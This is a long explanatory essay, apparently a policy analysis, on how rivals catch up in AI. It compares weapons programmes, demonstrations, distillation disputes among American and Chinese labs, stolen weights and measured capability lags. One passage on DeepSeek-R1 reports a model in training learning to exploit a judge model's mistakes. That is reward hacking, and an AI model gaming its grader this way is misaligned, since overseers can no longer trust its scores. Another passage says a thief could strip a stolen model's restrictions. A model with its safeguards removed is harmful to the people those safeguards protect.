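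"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" gives two reasons why advanced weapons are hard to copy. First, a follower needs the laboratories, machines and skilled people to use what it learns, which economists call absorptive capacity. The more complex the weapon, the more of this capacity a follower needs. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 by the 2010s, and three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth. Second, the relevant knowledge is now spread across whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring a rival only a fraction of what the team knew.

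During the Cold War, spies told Soviet submarine builders how the Americans made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from Japan's Toshiba, with Norwegian controllers, in violation of Western export rules.

A country can struggle to reproduce even its own technology. When the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank, it had few records of how it had made it in the 1980s, and most of the people who knew had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Only six years after F-22 production stopped, restarting it would have cost an estimated $10 billion.

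Copying also saved China fairly little money on each aircraft. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 percent. These per-aircraft costs exclude most of what an imitator might save on research.

This is strong evidence that stolen plans don't guarantee a quick copy, but it comes from only two cases, which differ in more than complexity. Germany was already a leading industrial power in 1906, while Chinese industry in the 1990s was far behind in military aviation. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, a 2019 review in The Diplomat, found the argument convincing for very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but less so for other military technology. By the mid-2020s, China was also fitting its own engines to the J-20, and outside analysts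 estimated that it had built more J-20s than the United States had built F-22s.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A thief who gets a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and so avoids the obstacle that took the Soviet Union the longest to overcome. But the B-29 example suggests that a follower with the leader's old model may not know how to build a better one.

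AI companies also sell their best systems, or versions of them, to the public, so competitors can buy and examine them. In this respect, AI systems are more like the products Mansfield studied than like the F-22, which competitors can't buy. AI development depends on tacit knowledge too, such as a sense of which promising experiments will fail at scale. But the people who have this knowledge can often move to a nearby competitor, while an American designer of stealth fighters can't easily move to a Chinese manufacturer.

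Small defects also matter less in AI than in fighter jets. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Customers use AI models that make mistakes far more often than that. Gilli and Gilli also cite an estimate that the last 10 percent of perfection accounts for 40 percent of the cost of most projects. A follower in AI can often skip that last 10 percent and still have a product to sell.

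Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, and how long a follower has to wait for enough of them depends on where it starts. Companies already at the frontier have chips, staff and training systems, so they resemble Germany, with its steelworks and shipyards, more than the Soviet Union in 1945. A government that starts a programme only after someone else succeeds, with few chips and little experience, could easily need years.

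The largest difference from the battleship and bomb races is that AI can itself do research. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, although Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition. AI research could help a follower rediscover know-how that it can't copy. It could also make a four-year lag like the Soviet Union's leave a follower much further behind, because the leader could advance faster than the Americans did working at an ordinary human pace.

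## What rivals learn from a demonstration

A developer can demonstrate a system without releasing its weights or explaining how it trained them. Rivals then know what the system can do and have to work out the rest from its behaviour, its price, the developer's publications, and people who have worked for or with the developer. In the two best-documented AI cases, rivals had a good copy in about four to eight months.

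### Knowing that it can be done

Epoch AI compares the effect of a breakthrough on other developers to that of the first four-minute mile on other runners. Roger Bannister ran it in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. Landy had already run the mile in about four minutes and two seconds several times, so he might well have broken the barrier that summer without Bannister's example, although the popular story is that runners got faster because they now knew it was possible. In most AI examples, it is also unclear how much the demonstration helped, because the companies that followed fastest were usually working on the problem already.

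Knowing that a method works is most useful to a team whose own experiments keep failing. Suppose researchers think there is a 30 percent chance that a method can work and that, if it can, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. After five failures, they should put the chance that the method can work at about 12 percent. Their next attempt then has only a 2.5 percent chance of success, and a sensible manager might stop the project. If a rival shows that the method works, the next attempt has a 20 percent chance, however many have failed.

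Rivals often learn less than that from a demonstration, since the leader may have used a different method. OpenAI revealed more when it released o1-preview, the first version of its reasoning model o1, on September 12, 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach the model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. Rivals therefore knew roughly which method was worth persisting with.

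### What customers can measure

Users of o1 could see that it took longer over hard problems. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from them, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but it charged for the hidden text and told customers how many tokens, or pieces of text, it contained. A competitor could pay for a thousand answers and measure how much more the model reasoned about the difficult questions. The competitor would then know what to aim for, but not how to train a model to do it.

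A rival can roughly estimate a model's size from its speed. To generate each token, the chips have to read from memory all the weights the model uses for that token. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens a second for one customer, and a rival guesses that it runs on eight chips that can each read 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Together, the chips can read about 270 billion bytes per token. If each weight takes up one byte, the model uses at most about 270 billion weights for each token.

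Epoch AI infers from speed that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the full-size models. Such estimates can be badly wrong, because a rival has to guess the hardware, and a developer can speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens for it to check at once. Price is a weaker clue, because outsiders don't know how much profit it includes or whether the developer is selling at a loss.

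### Papers, staff and suppliers

Frontier companies publish a system card with most new models. The card describes the model's abilities, safety tests and known risks, but seldom explains in detail how the company trained it. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety.

Earlier publications and hires can show where a company is heading. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points to two public signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning before o1. OpenAI had published a paper on process rewards, which give a model credit for each correct step instead of only for the final answer. It had also hired Noam Brown, known for poker programs that search through possible moves. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing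 research on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Rivals could easily have taken these signs too literally. While developing its own reasoning model, R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried both process rewards and a search method from game-playing programs, but used neither in the end.

If OpenAI had run into such dead ends too, a new hire from OpenAI could have warned DeepSeek about them. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from companies with more compute to companies with less, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. California makes such moves easier, because its courts generally won't enforce a contract that forbids an employee to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still limits what employees may take with them, but they can remember which experiments failed.

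Recruiters can also learn from a published paper whom to approach. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) name the person who proposed the model's main training algorithm and the two who first showed that the approach worked. They mark at least five contributors as having left the team, none of them among the 18 core contributors.

Developers also share suppliers of chips, cloud computing and training data. A data company that works for several of them can tell from their orders which skills each is trying to teach its models. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to move its work to other suppliers. This shows that developers worry about leaks through suppliers, but not how often such leaks happen.

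### How RoseTTAFold followed AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, built by DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A team at the University of Washington led work on a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The table compares this case with DeepSeek's response to o1.

| | AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's announcement | November 30, 2020 | September 12, 2024 |
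| Follower's publication | July 15, 2021 | January 20, 2025 |
| Time between them | 7.5 months | 4.3 months |
| Leader's score | 90.2% | 79.2% |
| Follower's score | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| Leader's training compute | $3\times10^{21}$ operations | about $4\times10^{25}$ |
| Follower's training compute | $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations | about $4\times10^{24}$ |

The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The protein scores measure how closely predicted shapes matched real ones in CASP14, a blind prediction contest that AlphaFold 2 won easily. The o1 and R1 scores come from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

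DeepMind described five main features of AlphaFold 2 at the contest's conference:

1. It started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, instead of statistics calculated from them.
2. It used attention, which is better at relating distant parts of a protein.
3. It passed information back and forth between one track for sequences and another for distances within the protein.
4. It adjusted the positions of atoms directly.
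5. DeepMind trained the whole network together, from the input sequence to the final shape.

DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, the error measures used in training and many other details until it published its paper, on the same day as RoseTTAFold's. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, report trying many different ways to pass information between parts of the network. Their first version had two tracks, like DeepMind's, and did considerably better than the team's earlier method, which had been the next best in the contest after AlphaFold 2. They then added a third track for three-dimensional positions, which exchanged information with the other two throughout. AlphaFold 2 dealt with those positions only after it had processed the rest, so the academics' design was partly their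 own.

The RoseTTAFold team worked faster than the publication dates suggest. Their system was already running in an automated public test on May 15, 2021, less than six months after DeepMind's announcement.

RoseTTAFold was still clearly less accurate than DeepMind's system, perhaps more because of limited hardware than a lack of ideas. The team's chips had too little memory to train on whole large proteins, so the researchers used pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also reported running several chips for days to make a single prediction. RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip for a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, after a search for related sequences that took an hour and a half.

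The conditions were unusually good for a follower. The team was already second best in the world, and DeepMind had explained the main features of its design to its competitors. A company that had just built a generally capable system would probably reveal less about its design.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1-preview. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview came out in November 2024 and scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's R1 scored much higher, and DeepSeek explained how it had trained the model.

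The core of the method is simple. DeepSeek's researchers gave an existing model problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each, and the researchers scored every answer relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

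R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, learned to reason without being shown how. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. The researchers needed several more stages of training to produce R1, partly because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

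Guo and colleagues are unusually open about what failed:

- **Small models.** They started with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights. The answers got longer and more repetitive, but not meaningfully more accurate. The method worked only when they moved to models of 32 billion weights or more.
- **Process rewards.** They found it hard to define a single step of reasoning and hard to judge whether it was correct. When another model did the judging, the model in training learned to exploit its mistakes.
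- **Tree search.** This method explores many partial answers and expands the promising ones, as programs for chess and Go do with moves. Text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers struggled to train a model that could judge partial answers well enough.

A team that had tried only small models could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning didn't teach reasoning. After o1 came out, the team would have had good reason to try again with a bigger model.

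DeepSeek published its training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it didn't need o1 to get started. Guo and colleagues also applied the method to a mathematics model from August 2024, which was too old to have learned from o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for a conventionally trained version. But R1 wasn't completely independent of OpenAI, because the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add them on purpose.

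How close R1 came depends on the test. It narrowly beat o1 on the 2024 AIME but scored 75 percent to o1's 80 on the 2025 edition, which took place after R1's training. These comparisons used the December 17, 2024 version of o1, which was only about a month older than R1. On a broader set of tests, Cloutier and colleagues put the initial gap at 12.1 points. DeepSeek closed it with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

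The tenfold difference in compute is weak evidence of how much compute DeepSeek saved by seeing o1. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o, with relatively little extra compute for reasoning. If so, most of the difference comes from the underlying models.

Release dates may also overstate how long a well-equipped rival needs. The essay reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. The rumour is plausible because Anthropic already had a strong base model and plenty of chips.

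### Why a rival can't just follow the recipe

Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might need a new training run, which Epoch AI supposes takes three months. The leader in the earlier example, which gains 10 points a month, would gain another 30 points in that time.

DeepSeek avoided most of this delay because it could add reasoning to a base model it had already built. The main reasoning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days in total. If OpenAI's advance had been a new network design, DeepSeek would probably have had to train a new base model first.

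The 12-day figure also leaves out failed experiments. Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If they could copy working methods from the frontier, they could skip most of those experiments. But some may be attempts to improve on the leader's methods.

Companies benefit from each other's research. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a 10 percent increase in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3 percent. That benefit is substantial, but it is little evidence that a follower can do without its own research. Market value is also an imperfect measure of what a company has learned.

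### What leaders learn from followers

Leaders also copy followers. If a follower publishes a better method, the leader can try it with more compute. DeepSeek published R1's weights, training settings and failed attempts, while OpenAI revealed far less about o1. OpenAI could therefore learn more from DeepSeek's paper than DeepSeek could from OpenAI's announcement.

DeepMind's AlphaFold may be another example. RoseTTAFold could predict how several proteins fit together, although its team had trained it only on single proteins. *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins*, a review of research methods, says this led DeepMind to release AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for groups of proteins. But the review is unreliable on this history, since it also describes RoseTTAFold as a modification of AlphaFold 2's code, which DeepMind hadn't yet released. Predicting groups of proteins was an obvious next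 step, and DeepMind may have planned it anyway.

A follower can keep its own discoveries secret to stop the leader from using them, but then it loses the help of outside researchers who would have built on them. It also loses some of the reputation that attracts good staff.

### When the leader shows nothing

If a company uses its best system only for its own research, rivals have no answers to collect, no prices to compare and perhaps no reason to think that anything has changed.

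Companies normally build a model some time before they show it to outsiders. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a follower started only at such a release and then took as long as DeepSeek did after o1-preview, it would finish more than 11 months after the leader had trained its model. External safety tests may also come late. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety organisation, one company said external tests had finished only after it deployed the model broadly to its own staff.

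Secrecy matters most if the leader is using its system to build the next one. In October 2026, Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, an article for TIME, described a new report on how AI companies were pursuing self-improving AI as "a rare look" at that work. Until then, the public had relied largely on figures that the companies chose to release:

- In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.
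- In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, explain that Claude could complete most of such a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.
- OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the system could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

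Rivals could tell from this that AI was doing a lot of useful research at both companies, but not how the companies had trained it to do so. They also couldn't tell how much faster the companies' models were improving as a result, because an engineer who ships eight times as much code isn't necessarily making eight times as much progress.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had much better access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

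METR could still publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Rivals therefore learned that a large speed-up was possible and roughly how large it was, but not how to achieve it.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had been less precise, putting the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Rivals and governments that relied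 on the public report could have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

OpenAI has argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside AI companies. But evidence detailed enough for outsiders to check would probably help competitors too, so a leader has reason not to disclose everything. Even when a report is redacted, rivals may learn the missing details from people they hire. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a rival may know much of what METR had to leave out.

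## Copying from the system itself

A rival learns more from using the leader's system than from only seeing a demonstration. It can train its own model on the system's answers or use the system to speed up its own research. A rival that steals the weights can do both indefinitely because the leader can't cut off its access.

### How distillation works

Suppose a follower wants its model to solve mathematics problems as well as the leader's does. It would go through roughly these steps:

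1. It collects many problems of the kind it cares about.
2. It gives them to the leader's model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by comparing them with known solutions.
4. It trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers on whatever the student still does badly.

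In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the student gave that token. A token that the student thought had a 10 percent chance adds 2.3 to the total, and one that it thought had a 90 percent chance adds only 0.1. After many worked solutions, the student becomes more likely to set up a problem or check a step as the teacher would.

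In the distillation method Google researchers developed in 2015, a student model learned from the probabilities a teacher model gave to all the possible answers. A paying customer usually sees only the teacher's text, which contains much less information. Epoch AI therefore considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on another model's text, but people still commonly use it.

Distillation is ordinary and often legitimate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash models (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

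A teacher can also write practice problems for the student or grade its answers. Grading is especially useful for tasks such as legal writing, where a computer can't check the answer against a known solution.

### How much a student learns

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, on an easier set of mathematics problems called MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

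| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to R1, even though R1 has 671 billion weights, only some of which it uses for each token. The smallest still does well on MATH but does poorly on everything else. Its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not much better than guessing, since each question has four possible answers. Someone who looked only at the MATH scores could easily think distillation had preserved nearly all of R1's ability.

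Copying R1 also worked better than repeating its training on a small scale. The 32-billion-weight model scored 47 percent on AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, compared with 72.6 percent after distillation.

The compute savings are harder to estimate. The R1 results suggest that distillation can replace several times as much initial training compute on GPQA, and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such large savings on single tests and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, though distillation may explain only part of that result. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini model does considerably worse on some tests.

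These comparisons measure different things, and none directly measures how much compute a developer would need to match the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate that distillation could cut that compute several-fold is therefore weakly supported.

### Why a follower needs more than a good teacher

A student learns best what its teacher's answers cover. A follower that collects mostly mathematics and programming answers may get a model that does well on tests of those subjects but disappoints customers who use it for anything else. Small students can also store fewer facts, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling them. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

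Imitation also works less well for long tasks. A student doing an hour of programming will eventually make a mistake that its teacher wouldn't have made, and the teacher's examples may not show how to recover from it. With reinforcement learning, the student can learn from its own mistakes, but the follower has to build suitable tasks, score the attempts and pay for the computing. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by Epoch AI, thinks models usually need a lot of reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings.

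For these reasons, Toner says that distillation can't steal a whole model. It lets a follower speed up or skip some stages of development.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of violating its terms of service to train their models on Claude's answers. It reported more than 16 million exchanges, mostly aimed at programming, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

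Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were about as long, the totals would be very different:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 100 billion |

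Distilling R1 into a smaller model takes about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected far more than that, but DeepSeek probably couldn't have, at least in the exchanges Anthropic found. However, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and those grades may be more useful per token.

Anthropic released a new model while it was monitoring MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. A follower can evidently start learning from a release almost at once, though it may then need weeks or months to turn the answers into a better model of its own.

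Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, partly from data attached to their requests. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic also has a stake in the issue because it supports chip export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. But OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns, and Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models.

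In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned of organised campaigns to copy American models at a fraction of the cost, according to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026). In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the Indian news site ThePrint reported.

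The argument became angrier after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which had become publicly available only two weeks earlier. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

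Xian's reply is good evidence that Fable wasn't the main source of K3's abilities. But it doesn't rule out some use of Fable in the last stage of training, because that stage can be short. DeepSeek's main reasoning runs for R1 took less than 12 days. The reply also doesn't address the use of older Claude models. The copyright objection is about whether distillation is theft, and Moonshot could have distilled Claude either way.

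In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a much broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies developed their own models.

The advisory doesn't support that last claim well. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't explain the original R1's success. Frontier developers also start by training on trillions of words. Billions of tokens from a rival could provide much of the data for later training, but only a tiny part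 of the data for that first stage.

China's commerce ministry had already rejected the accusations over K3. Its spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that American companies distilled Chinese models too. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

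The ministry was right that American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot lets anyone download K2.5, while Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

Chinese developers very probably trained on American models' answers, but how much they gained is much less certain. Toner thinks this distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely, and that several other factors matter at least as much, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. The analysts Osmonbekov interviewed also gave much of the credit to efficient algorithms.

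### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A follower can benefit from the leader's model without copying its answers. Parker Whitfill, an economics researcher, has used this point to question whether recursive self-improvement would protect a lead. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which then trains GPT-8. A follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and would then have the better model without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8.

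But OpenAI would have GPT-8 too, probably months before its customers did, and could start on GPT-9 first. It would also have the training data, the software and the lessons from earlier generations. A follower with fewer chips would probably stay behind. Whitfill's argument does show that self-improvement needn't widen the gap, because if the leader sells a system that does excellent AI research, its rivals' research speeds up too.

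Something like this already happens on a small scale. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own software. If so, Anthropic's tool was directly helping a competitor's engineers work faster, whether or not MiniMax also trained on the tool's output.

The leader could forbid rivals to use its system for AI research, but it would have trouble enforcing the rule. Distillation can leave a recognisable pattern, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill, but a request to fix slow software looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or an AI company. Toner warns that stricter checks would also block some legitimate customers.

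### What it costs to withhold the best model

The surest defence is not to sell the best system. The leader could use it privately and sell an older model, a narrow product or finished work, such as a program the system has written. It could also limit each customer's use, which might let an ordinary business write its software but prevent a rival from running thousands of automated AI researchers. A milder defence is to hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

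Withholding a better model from sale can cost a company a lot of money. In July 2026, Fable cost $50 per million tokens of output and Kimi K3 cost $15, according to Fortune. Suppose a company could sell 100 trillion tokens a month at Fable's price, for $5 billion. If it sold only an older model no better than K3, competition might push the price down to $15 and its monthly revenue to $1.5 billion. Over six months, it would lose $21 billion in sales.

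The true cost could be higher or lower. Some customers would stay for reasons other than ability, such as security or good support, and others would use more of a cheaper model. If customers left, the company could use the spare chips for research, but it would learn less from customers, and the competitors they moved to would have more money for their own data centres.

How much the leader loses by withholding its newest model depends mostly on how far ahead it is. A company with a two-year lead could sell last year's model and still have the best product on the market. With a one-month lead, it would fall behind its competitors' products almost immediately. Withholding would also do little to prevent copying, because a follower could distil another company's model that was nearly as strong. Three companies now share the frontier, so withholding would probably work only if all of them did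 it, or if one pulled well ahead.

### What a thief gets from stolen weights

A rival that steals the weights can copy the system even if the leader sells nothing. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to steal. The rival gets a model that took a world-class team months of work and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It can modify the model, remove its restrictions and see any reasoning that the leader hid from customers. It can also train other models on the stolen model's answers, without the leader limiting how many questions it asks.

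A rival that steals the model can't run more copies than its chips allow. It also doesn't get the training data, the software that trained the model or the record of failed experiments. It can train the stolen model further, and perhaps improve it considerably, but making a larger successor with a new design is a different task.

The earlier example of a follower 60 points behind shows how a stolen model loses its value. On the day of the theft, the gap falls to zero. If the leader keeps gaining 10 points a month, the follower's own research adds 2, and diffusion still closes 13 percent of the gap each month, then after $t$ months the gap is

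$$G(t) = 60\left(1 - e^{-0.133t}\right)$$

It is back to 33 points after six months and 48 after a year. A second theft would close it again.

This changes if the stolen model is itself a good AI researcher. If it raises the follower's own progress from 2 to 6 points a month, the gap eventually grows back to only 30 points, half its previous size. If the follower's research became as fast as the leader's, the gap wouldn't reopen at all.

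Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that China could start its own intelligence explosion if it stole an automated AI researcher. He argues that China might even reach superintelligence before the United States if it took fewer precautions. It would need enough chips to run a great many automated researchers and their experiments, and Aschenbrenner expected it to be able to build those chips.

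### How well companies protect their weights

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could infiltrate American AI laboratories almost trivially. Later writers were less dramatic, but they didn't call the weights safe. The security ratings that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited in 2025 put AI companies well below the level needed to keep out a determined state. In April 2026, Toner still described the companies as vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

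Toner's examples of successful thefts involve other kinds of secrets. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company developed its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies.

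None of these thieves is known to have obtained a frontier model's weights, but a thief who did would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not notice. Together, the three cases involved methods, training data and chip designs, which are much of what a thief with only the weights would lack. Chip designs are the least useful of these to a country that can't manufacture the chips.

### Governments as barriers to copying

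Besides restricting chips, the United States has threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for distillation. Sanctions might deter future distillation, but they can't remove what a model has already learned. They could also cut American companies off from useful Chinese models. The Chinese commerce ministry said that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off this access.

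On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad. It would exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

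The draft could make it harder for American companies to learn from unpublished Chinese methods. It would do much less to stop distillation, because it doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. If a Chinese company took the lead, its rivals abroad could still train on its model's answers as long as it sold them access.

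## How far behind followers have been

In 2026 the best followers have usually been four to eight months behind the leaders on broad tests of ability. Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use but not download. Nearly all of the best open-weight models now come from China, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between Chinese and American developers.

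### How to measure a lag in months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model scored no higher. On average, that date was four months earlier. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at three months.

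Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. A lag like this keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears.

The four-month average is lower partly because Epoch's test is lenient. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, even if it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

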